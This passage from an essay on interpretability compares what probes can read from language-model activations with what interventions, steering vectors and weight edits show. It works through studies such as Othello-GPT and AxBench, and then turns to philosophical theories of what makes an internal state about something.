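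A model that followed the instruction to lie would turn evidence that a statement is true into the answer "False", so removing that evidence should have made "True" more common. It made "True" less common, but Gemma was answering "True" to 89 percent of the statements and so was hardly following the instruction. The interventions provide good evidence of information "for", but they leave open what the information is about.

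### Tokyo, Japan and Asia

A direction can be easy to read in several models but affect the output of only some. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" and "a dolphin is a cetacean". For each kind of fact, they fitted a linear map from the activation for the smaller category to a later activation for the larger one. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each larger category, such as "part of Japan".

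Two tests used these directions. The reading test picks the category whose direction best matches the activation. The editing test subtracts the correct category's direction at every layer and adds the direction for another category. It succeeds if the model then assigns the new category a higher probability than the correct one. The table gives the success percentages for reading, then editing.

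| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

For organisms, reading works about as well in Qwen3 14B as in Qwen3 8B, but editing succeeds only a third as often in the 14B model. Sakata and colleagues ran good controls. Reading accuracy fell below 2 percent when they shuffled the correct categories, and random edits of the same size almost never worked in Llama 3.1 8B.

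Sakata and colleagues conclude only that, in the weak cases, the directions they found have little control over the model's predictions. A failed edit is evidence about one direction and one way of changing it, and doesn't show that Qwen3 14B fails to use the fact that a dolphin is a cetacean. The experiment included only facts that the models had already got right in a multiple-choice test, so the information must have reached the answer somehow.

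A map fitted to one domain can often read categories in another, but its edits mostly fail there. With a single map for all domains, the reading score for Llama 3.1 8B was 66 percent and the editing score was 36 percent. Separate maps for each domain and level of the hierarchy raised these to 75 and 56 percent. An observer can therefore use cues common to many domains, while changing the model's answer depends more on directions specific to one.

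In one edit, Sakata and colleagues changed the direct category for the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia, though they had not edited those facts. Across similar edits to locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended 30 percent of the time, the region 56 percent and the continent 63 percent. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not change more often than the country. The "part of Morocco" direction probably also carries information about Africa, so its label describes only part of what the edit changes.

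### "The hidden state knows"

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer and a probe recovers the right one from its activations. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight open models about cause and effect in situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense. On 80 questions where the two conflicted, the probe gave the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9 percent of the time in every model. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

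Ding and Zhang describe this as a case where "the hidden state knows" but the answer doesn't reflect it. Elsewhere they more carefully define "encode" by what a probe can recover under certain controls, and say they are not claiming human-like understanding. Under that definition, the evidence establishes only information "as" reality. "Knows" suggests that the state presents the answer as true, which a probe can't show.

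Their controls also weaken the narrower claim. They acknowledge that the labels in the main test are partly confounded with question format, so they rely on a stricter set in which wording and causal structure vary separately. In Qwen-14B, both the probe and the model got every question in this set right, which leaves no gap between them to explain. When they left two kinds of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one kind fell to 8 percent, while the model still answered every question of that kind correctly. Anyone relying on the probe would have concluded that the model lacked information it was using.

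The interventions are hard to interpret too. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ding and Zhang removed the direction that best separates paired questions with opposite answers. This shrank the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair by 96 percent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But they derived the direction from the differences within pairs, so one would expect removing it to make the pairs more alike. Changing the activation's strength along this direction improved the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

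Copying the whole layer-27 activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copy may have carried over the other question's answer. The model has only 28 layers, so the activation at layer 27 almost determines the next word.

Changing the question gives better evidence that the model itself can use the information. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.263 when Ding and Zhang asked the ordinary "Yes" or "No" question, but 0.988 when they asked it to choose between two labelled options that gave the cause and effect in opposite orders. Information can evidently be "for" one task and not for another, even when the rest of the prompt is the same.

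### Perfect accuracy at all 32 layers

A probe can also score well just because two sets of inputs contain different words. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. They gave it 250 written navigation problems, which asked whether a series of moves led back to the start, and 250 logic problems built from words such as "True", "False" and "or". A probe could tell with perfect accuracy which kind of problem an activation came from at all 32 of the model's layers.

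Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of spatial reasoning. Navigation problems contain words such as "left" and "forward" and logic problems don't, so any sufficiently flexible probe could separate them.

They then took the difference between the average vectors for text and image tokens and removed that direction from the activations. Doing this at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on logic by 5.6. Removing the direction at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, but removing it at layer 20 caused no loss. The probe's perfect score did not indicate which layers mattered.

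The two experiments concern different properties, though. The probe used the whole activation to identify the type of problem, while the intervention removed a contrast between text and images. A probe limited to the removed direction was somewhat better at locating the effect. It scored 100 percent at layer 5 and averaged only 68 percent in the second half of the network, but it also averaged 98 percent from layers 7 to 15, so it still would not have singled out layer 5.

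The size of the causal effect also calls for caution. Before the change, Chameleon answered 42 percent of the navigation problems correctly, on a task where guessing "yes" or "no" should give about 50. Its score may have fallen to 14 percent partly because it stopped giving answers that could count as "yes" or "no". Its better score on logic makes general damage unlikely, but the model was already below chance on navigation, so it's a stretch to say it lost an ability to navigate.

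To avoid the vocabulary problem, Zhang and colleagues also probed navigation problems alone. They computed each endpoint with a program, then used a probe to predict whether it lay ahead of or behind the start. In Chameleon's layer 5, the probe was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for always choosing the more common answer. In Emu3, another model trained on text and images, the best probe was right 90 percent of the time, although Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 percent of the same problems correctly.

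Zhang and colleagues conclude that a missing decodable representation can't explain Emu3's failure, so the problem must be in how the model accesses or uses the information. This conclusion is too strong, because this probe may have computed the endpoint itself from cues in the wording. In Emu3, as in most of the models they tested, the probe did best at the embedding layer, where the network has barely begun to process the words.

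The opposite mismatch occurred in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the text-image direction at layer 8 cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 2 points. Yet a probe restricted to that direction distinguished navigation from logic problems only 54 percent of the time, compared with an average of 82.5 percent for random directions. A researcher looking for the direction that best separated the tasks would have missed this one. Zhang and colleagues call such a direction a "carrier" rather than a "register" of content, which separates its causal role from any claim about what it represents.

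### Do readable directions become causal later?

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked both what a probe could read from a model's internal states and what the model used during training. The experiment covered six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight stages. On four types of task, a probe scored at least 0.99 at every stage, including the earliest, 1,000 steps into a run of 143,000. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the end.

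Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding random directions. The effects did not clearly differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the probe's direction pushed the model away from the intended answer. It helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

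The results support only part of the claim in the paper's subtitle, that internal representations "become readable before they become causal". The representations do become readable, but they never become causal in any lasting way along the probe's direction. The one isolated success is very weak evidence, because 48 comparisons at Xun's threshold of two standard deviations would produce about two apparent effects by chance. Xun accepts that this success may be noise.

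The results don't show that the models ignored the information either. In the two largest models, the method's noise was greater than the largest effect found anywhere in the experiment, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Another direction might also have worked better.

It isn't clear how much of what the probe detected came from training. The models could barely answer the tasks at step 1,000, and the experiment did not compare them with untrained copies. The probe may have been detecting differences in the prompts that any network would preserve. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but Xun rates it as weak under rules fixed before the experiment.

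### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT comes closest to joining the two claims. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games to predict legal moves. The model saw lists of moves but never a board, yet its first choice of move was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy.

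Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent of squares at layer 7. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such a probe might have computed the board itself. The same probe was wrong on 26 percent of squares when it read an untrained network, so it could not have computed the whole board that accurately from barely processed moves. It might still have completed a calculation that the model had only begun.

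The next experiment largely answers that worry. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a change to one square, then let the model continue. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from layer 4 onwards, because later calculations tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

| Type of edited board | Mistakes per board if the predictions don't change | Mistakes per board after the edit |
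|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are stronger evidence, because the model can't have memorised which moves follow them. The result also shows more than that the activations affect the predictions, since the predictions changed to match the moves that the rules of Othello allow on each altered board. An effect unrelated to the information carried, like the map soaking up milk, would be very unlikely to match the rules so closely.

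So the evidence covers both information "as" and information "for", and ties them to nearly the same property. There is also a candidate for information "about" the board, because after an edit the model proposes moves that are legal on the altered board but may be illegal on the real one, much as a player would after misremembering a disc. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the edits as confirming that the board representation has a causal role.

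This test requires rules that specify exactly what each edit should do, and there are no similar rules for how a language model should answer after someone changes its "truth" direction.

### Black or white, mine or yours?

Even with these results, the description of what Othello-GPT represents needed correcting. Li and colleagues had concluded from the poor performance of their linear probes that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the probes did badly because of the labels they were given. The model records each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes work with those labels, and shifting activations along the probes' directions changes the predicted moves.

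A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Multiplying the two gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

colour = owner × turn

For example, a disc that is "yours" on white's turn gives −1 × −1 = +1, so it is black. A linear probe can't multiply the two values, so it has the same trouble with colour as it had with the toy network whose second unit encoded only whether a and b differed.

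The error rates fit this explanation well. About 47 percent of squares held a disc. A probe that could find every occupied square but had to guess the disc's colour would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5 percent of all squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1 percent, depending on the layer.

The original edits could not have distinguished colour from ownership, because changing a disc's colour on any one turn also changes its owner, so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. A test that separates them has to compare black's turns with white's. A direction that changes "yours" to "mine" should turn a white disc black when black is about to move, and a black disc white when white is. If editing along the same direction produces the right moves on both players' turns, ownership describes that direction better than colour.

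The earlier claim was partly right, because the activations do carry information about colour. Anyone who also knows whose turn it is can work out the colour from them. But the experimenters chose the categories black and white, and after a nearly perfect probe and a successful intervention, they had no reason to look for others.

Later work supports the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares both sets and finds that a linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer version of the model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe can also read which discs a move flips, a property in neither set of labels.

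### Sorting the mistakes

These cases contain several different mistakes, and some of the papers expose one while coming close to another.

| Mistake | Where it arises | What the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a correlation the wrong name | Early truth probes, as Levinstein and Herrmann show | "As", for an unidentified property |
| Assuming that whatever a probe weights heavily drives the output | Gemma's truth probe, as *Decodability is Not Causality* shows | "As" for the whole probe, "for" for some features |
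| Assuming that a failed edit means the information is unused | A tempting misreading of the Qwen3 14B results of Sakata and colleagues | "As", with the route to the answer unknown |
| Treating a probe's answer as the model's knowledge | "The hidden state knows", in Ding and Zhang | "As", and "for" when the question takes another form |
| Treating early decodability as a capacity the model fails to use | The explanation of Emu3's errors by Zhang and colleagues | "As", possibly from wording alone |
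| Announcing a causal stage that the results don't contain | The subtitle of Xun's paper | "As" |
| Taking the experimenter's categories for the model's | The black-and-white description by Li and colleagues | "As" and "for", and a candidate for "about" |

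## Does steering a model with a direction show what the direction represents?

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a direction to a model's activations changes the output in a certain way, but not that the direction represents whatever the new output is about. The direction that best steers a model towards a topic often differs from the one that best detects the topic. Steering can still be good evidence of what a direction represents, but only when its effects are hard to explain in other ways.

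### Making a steering vector

To make a steering vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher collects activations from texts that mention the bridge and from texts that don't, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the bridge) − mean(h without it)

The researcher then adds v at one layer while the model writes, at strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and adding it at half strength turns the activation (1, 1) into (2, 0.5).

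A sparse autoencoder's features can also be used as steering vectors. Each feature has one set of weights for computing how active it is and a separate direction for reconstructing the model's activation. Steering uses this direction, so even for a single feature, detection and steering use different vectors.

### Why a vector might produce text about X

If a model keeps mentioning the bridge after someone adds the vector, one might conclude that the vector represents the bridge. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of steering and related methods, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) take predictable changes in output as confirmation that a network uses the representations in question. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write in *Steering LLMs?* that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label.

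But the vector may only make certain words more likely. Because layers add to a running total, a vector added early can directly change the model's final score for each word. A vector that raised the scores of "bridge" and "Francisco" would fill the text with those words, whatever else it did. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that steering works better when a concept's direction lines up with the output vocabulary. Five kinds of fact could be decoded at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but their directions didn't line up with the output vocabulary there, and steering had no effect.

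The vector may also push the model into a state that it never normally enters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the change in activation when the model does the task unaided. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. When scaled down to natural size, they did very little. These figures cover only two combinations of model and task, but in both, steering succeeded without recreating the model's usual state at the steered layer.

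*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost no steered activation exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. This is less alarming than it sounds, because prompts are finite strings of tokens and can produce only a scattered set of activations. Almost any change to an activation, however small, would give one outside that set.

Different vectors can also have the same effect. If adding a vector u has no effect on later layers, then steering with v and with v + u produces the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine the whole vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their argument leaves open whether behaviour could determine the part of the vector that affects later layers.

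Their experiments are less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and classifiers rated the resulting texts much the same. But the random vectors changed the model's next-word scores 54 to 105 percent as much as the original steering had. In another test, two vectors 123 degrees apart counted as equivalent, which suggests that the classifiers were too insensitive to tell them apart.

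### Good detectors that steer badly

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored the same methods on detecting concepts and steering with them. They used 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training texts per concept. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, they gave the model ordinary instructions and added the concept's vector while it answered. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

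The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on detection.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
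| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but the best of them steers more than five times as well as the worst. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

A probe that detects a concept well can steer poorly, partly because its weights depend on variation unrelated to the concept. Suppose a concept raises two entries of an activation by 1 each, but the entries also vary for other reasons, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. If the entries vary independently, the best linear probe divides each entry's increase by its variance, giving weights of 1/9 and 1. Steering with these weights changes the first entry only a ninth as much as the second, although the concept normally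 changes both equally. If later layers mainly use the first entry, the steering will have little effect.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from a probe corrected in this way to the plain difference of means. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detection, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering along the difference of means. The best vector for "the truth direction" therefore depends on whether the test is detection or steering.

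The result for sentiment was less clear, since the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. But for both concepts, some other direction steered better than the best probe in nearly every layer tested.

A larger gap between two sets of activations doesn't predict better steering either. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the size of the gap explained 0.2 percent of the variation in how well steering worked.

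### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. They calculated its output score by amplifying the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely a token from the list became.

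Researchers scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features. Few features scored highly on both the input and output measures.

One early feature responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A later feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

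The model's response to the "primary" feature is better evidence of content than its response to the hair feature, even though by the usual test the hair feature represents hair and the "primary" feature represents nothing in particular. Repeating "school" makes sense if later layers treated the text as containing "primary", while the hair feature could just be an instruction to write "hair".

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times better than in AxBench, but much of that gain was present before they dropped any features. Wu and colleagues had reported AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers. At the same layers, Arad and colleagues' features scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering and 0.546 and 0.470 after.

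Better labels also narrow the gap between detection and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features whose activity matched the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several sites, these features steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning. Leaving output scores out of the selection made little difference, so a feature chosen for what it detects can steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), however, finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering.

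### Where a fact is and where an edit works

This problem came up earlier in work on editing a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. To locate a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" very unlikely. They then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. Separately, they edited the weights at one layer to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

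Editing did not work best at the layers where restoring activations helped most. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the benefit of restoring activations and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8 percent.

The second figure may understate how much location matters. Average edit success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But with other editing methods too, location explained at most about 3 more percentage points of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at others. On their reading, restoring activations shows where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where someone can change it.

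Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a more direct test on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads where truthfulness was easiest to read. Adding difference-of-means vectors at those heads made answers more truthful, and worked much better than adding them at 16 random heads. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads worked about as well as the selected ones. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

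Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour. That seems right for trained edits, because the training can supply information about truthful answers that the location lacks. A plain difference of means can supply less of this information, so its success at the selected heads is slightly stronger evidence. But the vectors for the random heads may have failed only because they were noisy.

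### Four days after Monday

Defenders of steering can reply that an effect that is specific, varies with steering strength and is consistent across tasks is much better evidence of what a direction represents than one changed output. How much better depends on how well other explanations predict the same effect.

Suppose a vector is meant to change the day in a question from Monday to Thursday. If it works, the model should answer "Monday" instead of "Friday" when asked which day comes four days after Monday. A vector that only promoted the word "Thursday" would produce "Thursday". One that only promoted the word "Monday" would pass this test but fail when the question asked for two days after Monday, where the answer should be "Saturday".

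If a vector without the right content produces the predicted day one time in seven, it has a 1 in 343 chance of passing three independent questions. Reliably passing all three would be strong evidence that a vector doesn't merely promote words. Extra text about Thursdays is almost no evidence either way, because it is roughly as likely if the vector promotes words as if it represents the day.

Varied tasks are a better test than many similar questions. A vector that moved the answer forward by three days, without changing the starting day, would produce the expected answer to every question of the same kind. Asking how many letters the starting day has would distinguish it from a vector that changed the starting day from Monday to Thursday, because "Monday" has six letters and "Thursday" has eight.

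If pushing harder along a direction only produces more text about X, that is weak evidence that the direction represents X, since a direction that merely promotes words about X would do the same. The evidence is better if each intermediate step has its own correct output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers models on questions about days, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the models' natural activations. Steering along the curve gave outputs close to the models' normal ones, while steering in a straight line gave outputs far from them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds the same when steering predictions about numbers. Both results suggest that steering changes the represented content rather than putting the model in an unusual state, but only when it follows the curve, and most steering vectors move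 activations in a straight line.

To tell whether a steering effect is specific, researchers need a comparison with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The rate of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Random directions with the same side effects raised the rate by 1 to 9 points on the first group, so the "unknown" direction does more than disturb the model.

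It is less clear what the vector represents. Sadeghi and Becker made it by comparing questions the model never answered correctly with questions it sometimes answered correctly. The model had already declined to answer 68 to 92 percent of the questions it never got right. The vector could therefore just as easily be an instruction to say "I don't know" as a sign that the model lacks the answer.

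## What makes an internal state about something?

Neither probes nor interventions settle what makes an activation about one thing rather than another. Philosophers of mind debated the same question about brains long before language models existed. Most of them agree that correlation alone isn't enough, but they disagree about what else is needed. Whether a language model's activations can be about cities and people, or only about text, depends partly on which answer is right.

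### Dogs, and horses in poor light

It seems natural to say that an internal state represents whatever causes it, but this makes mistakes hard to explain. Suppose a certain pattern of activity occurs in a woman's brain whenever she sees a dog, and one evening a horse in poor light causes the same pattern. We want to say that she has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the pattern represents whatever causes it, it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and she made no mistake because a horse in poor light was there.

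The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that anyone making strong claims about what neural networks represent has to deal with it too.

Better statistics don't explain how a pattern can misrepresent something. If dogs caused the pattern on 95 occasions and horses in poor light caused it on 5, "dog" fits 95 percent of the occasions, while "dog, or horse in poor light" fits all of them. Choosing the strongest correlation would select the second content, under which the pattern is never wrong. The same difficulty arose with the toy network's miscopying unit.

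The pattern also correlates with each step in the causal chain from the dog to the brain, such as the light reflected from the dog's fur and the image on the retina. The chain is longer for a language model. An activation that occurs when a text mentions dogs correlates with the token "dog", the words that usually surround it, what the writer had in mind and, more loosely, dogs.

### Worms and cardboard

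Teleosemantics, an influential group of theories, explains what a state is about in terms of functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that stops pumping still has that function. Functions therefore allow for failure in a way that correlations don't.

In Fred Dretske's 1988 version, a state represents what it has acquired the function of indicating. An animal has many internal states that correlate with things around it. Through learning, one of them comes to control a movement because of what it correlates with, and indicating that thing becomes its function. The main attraction of this account is that what the state represents helps to explain the movement. For example, a state that correlated with food now makes the animal reach out because of that correlation. Training a neural network is similar in this respect, since it strengthens the influence of units whose values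 help to produce the right output.

A state's history of success is usually consistent with several accounts of its function. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs tried to catch cardboard cutouts that were shaped and moved like worms, as they would real worms. In the wild, things that looked and moved like that were nearly always worms, and worms were food. A state that indicated wormlike shape and movement therefore also indicated worms and food, so the frog's history doesn't settle which of the three it was the state's function to indicate.

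Ruth Millikan (1984) focuses instead on the consumer, the part of the system that takes the state as input and acts on it. On her view, a state represents whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job the way it did in the past. Catching things fed the frog's ancestors only when those things were food, so the frog's state represents food. A frog that snaps at cardboard has misrepresented it as food.

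This account works well for false alarms. Baker and colleagues point out that some animals do best by overestimating danger, because running away needlessly does them little harm. Suppose an alarm state is right one time in ten. It may correlate much better with rustling grass than with predators, but running away only helps when there is a predator, so the state represents predators. The same reasoning applies to the toy network if its task is to report b. The first unit copies a, but the output is right only when the unit matches b, so on Millikan's account the unit is about b.

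The best-known difficulty for Millikan's account is Donald Davidson's "Swampman". Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy walks and talks just as the person would, but it has no history, so on Millikan's account its states represent nothing. The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both, but on this account only the trained model's activations would have content.

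Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) softens this result. Shea ties content to relations that a system exploits and that explain its success at a task. Such a relation may be a correlation, or a match in structure like the one between a map and a town. A task is an outcome stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. Swampman's states have no content at first, but they can acquire it as Swampman learns.

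Shea applies this to frogs that catch flies. Frogs kept their habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and black. This doesn't settle whether the frog's internal state represents "fly" or "nutritious object", but a frog that catches a small black pellet is wrong on either reading.

The best reason to accept such an account is that it explains robust success. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. What it wants and where it represents the feeder to be can explain every case, whereas an explanation in terms of its neurons and muscles would be different each time.

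Cameron Yetman objects in *Representation in large language models* that a representation's content shouldn't depend on whether using it leads to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, successful or not. The example is less convincing for internal states, because a paper map has makers who meant people to use it properly. If an internal state had only ever made a system fail, it is hard to see what would make that state about Toronto.

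### Content from use

Functional role theories start from how a state interacts with other states. They work best for words like "and". Anyone who accepts "it is cold and wet" should accept "it is wet", and anyone who accepts both "it is cold" and "it is wet" should accept "it is cold and wet". Those inferences seem to be all there is to the meaning of "and", which doesn't correlate with anything in particular. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers makes a similar point about addition and democracy, which theories based on information explain less well than perception.

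If a state's content were just its role in the system, though, the same system of states could fit more than one world. If we swapped "east" and "west" throughout a large set of true sentences about where towns lie, along with related words such as "sunrise" and "sunset", every inference that worked before would still work, but the sentences would now be false. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that indefinitely many coherent networks of representations are possible, and that only some connection with the world can explain why a system has an appropriate one.

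Harding mentions two ways to connect a state's role to the world. One is to let the role determine part of the content, while something else, such as a causal link, determines what the state refers to. The other is to count the system's interactions with its surroundings as part of the role. Either way, an activation that nothing downstream uses has no role, so a wholly role-based theory gives it no content, even if a probe can read it easily.

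### Which methods rely on which theory?

Interpretability researchers rarely state a theory of content, but their methods tend to assume one. Chalmers sorts these methods by whether they rely on information or on use. Probing relies on information, as does naming a unit after the inputs that activate it. Naming a unit after the effect of amplifying it relies on use.

Causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Hase and colleagues used to locate facts, relies almost entirely on how a network uses its internal states. Researchers have used it to choose where to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model may even advise tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower", which makes it doubtful that the edit changed a general belief about where the tower is.

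He also warns against reading content into every labelled feature. One sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a model, like a person, can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may reflect a tendency to flatter without representing sycophancy.

### Testing Harding's three conditions

Harding takes three conditions from the philosophical literature (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) and turns each into an experiment. In one example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it should prefer "waves" to "wave". The experiments would look like this:

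| Condition | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train probes to read whether nouns are singular or plural | The probes do well on new sentences |
| Use | Make this information harder to read and leave the rest of the activation alone | BERT becomes less sure which verb to choose |
| Misrepresentation | Where BERT chooses the wrong verb, move the activation towards the correct reading | BERT's choice improves |

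The experiment on use is a stricter version of the removal tests described earlier. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a noun's number, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit has to make every plausible probe less certain about the number. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99 percent has 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and one that gives it 50 percent has 1 bit, the maximum. Probes for other properties, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, should give nearly the same answers after the edit.

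The output also has to get worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent, losing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring both closer to 50 percent. A change to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" might make the model's answers worse, but the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

No one can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so Harding presents the scheme as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. It still helps in judging existing methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) cites Harding's version of the objection that amnesic probing can't separate a property from others that correlate with it. Where no edit can separate two properties, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which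 of them the activations represent.

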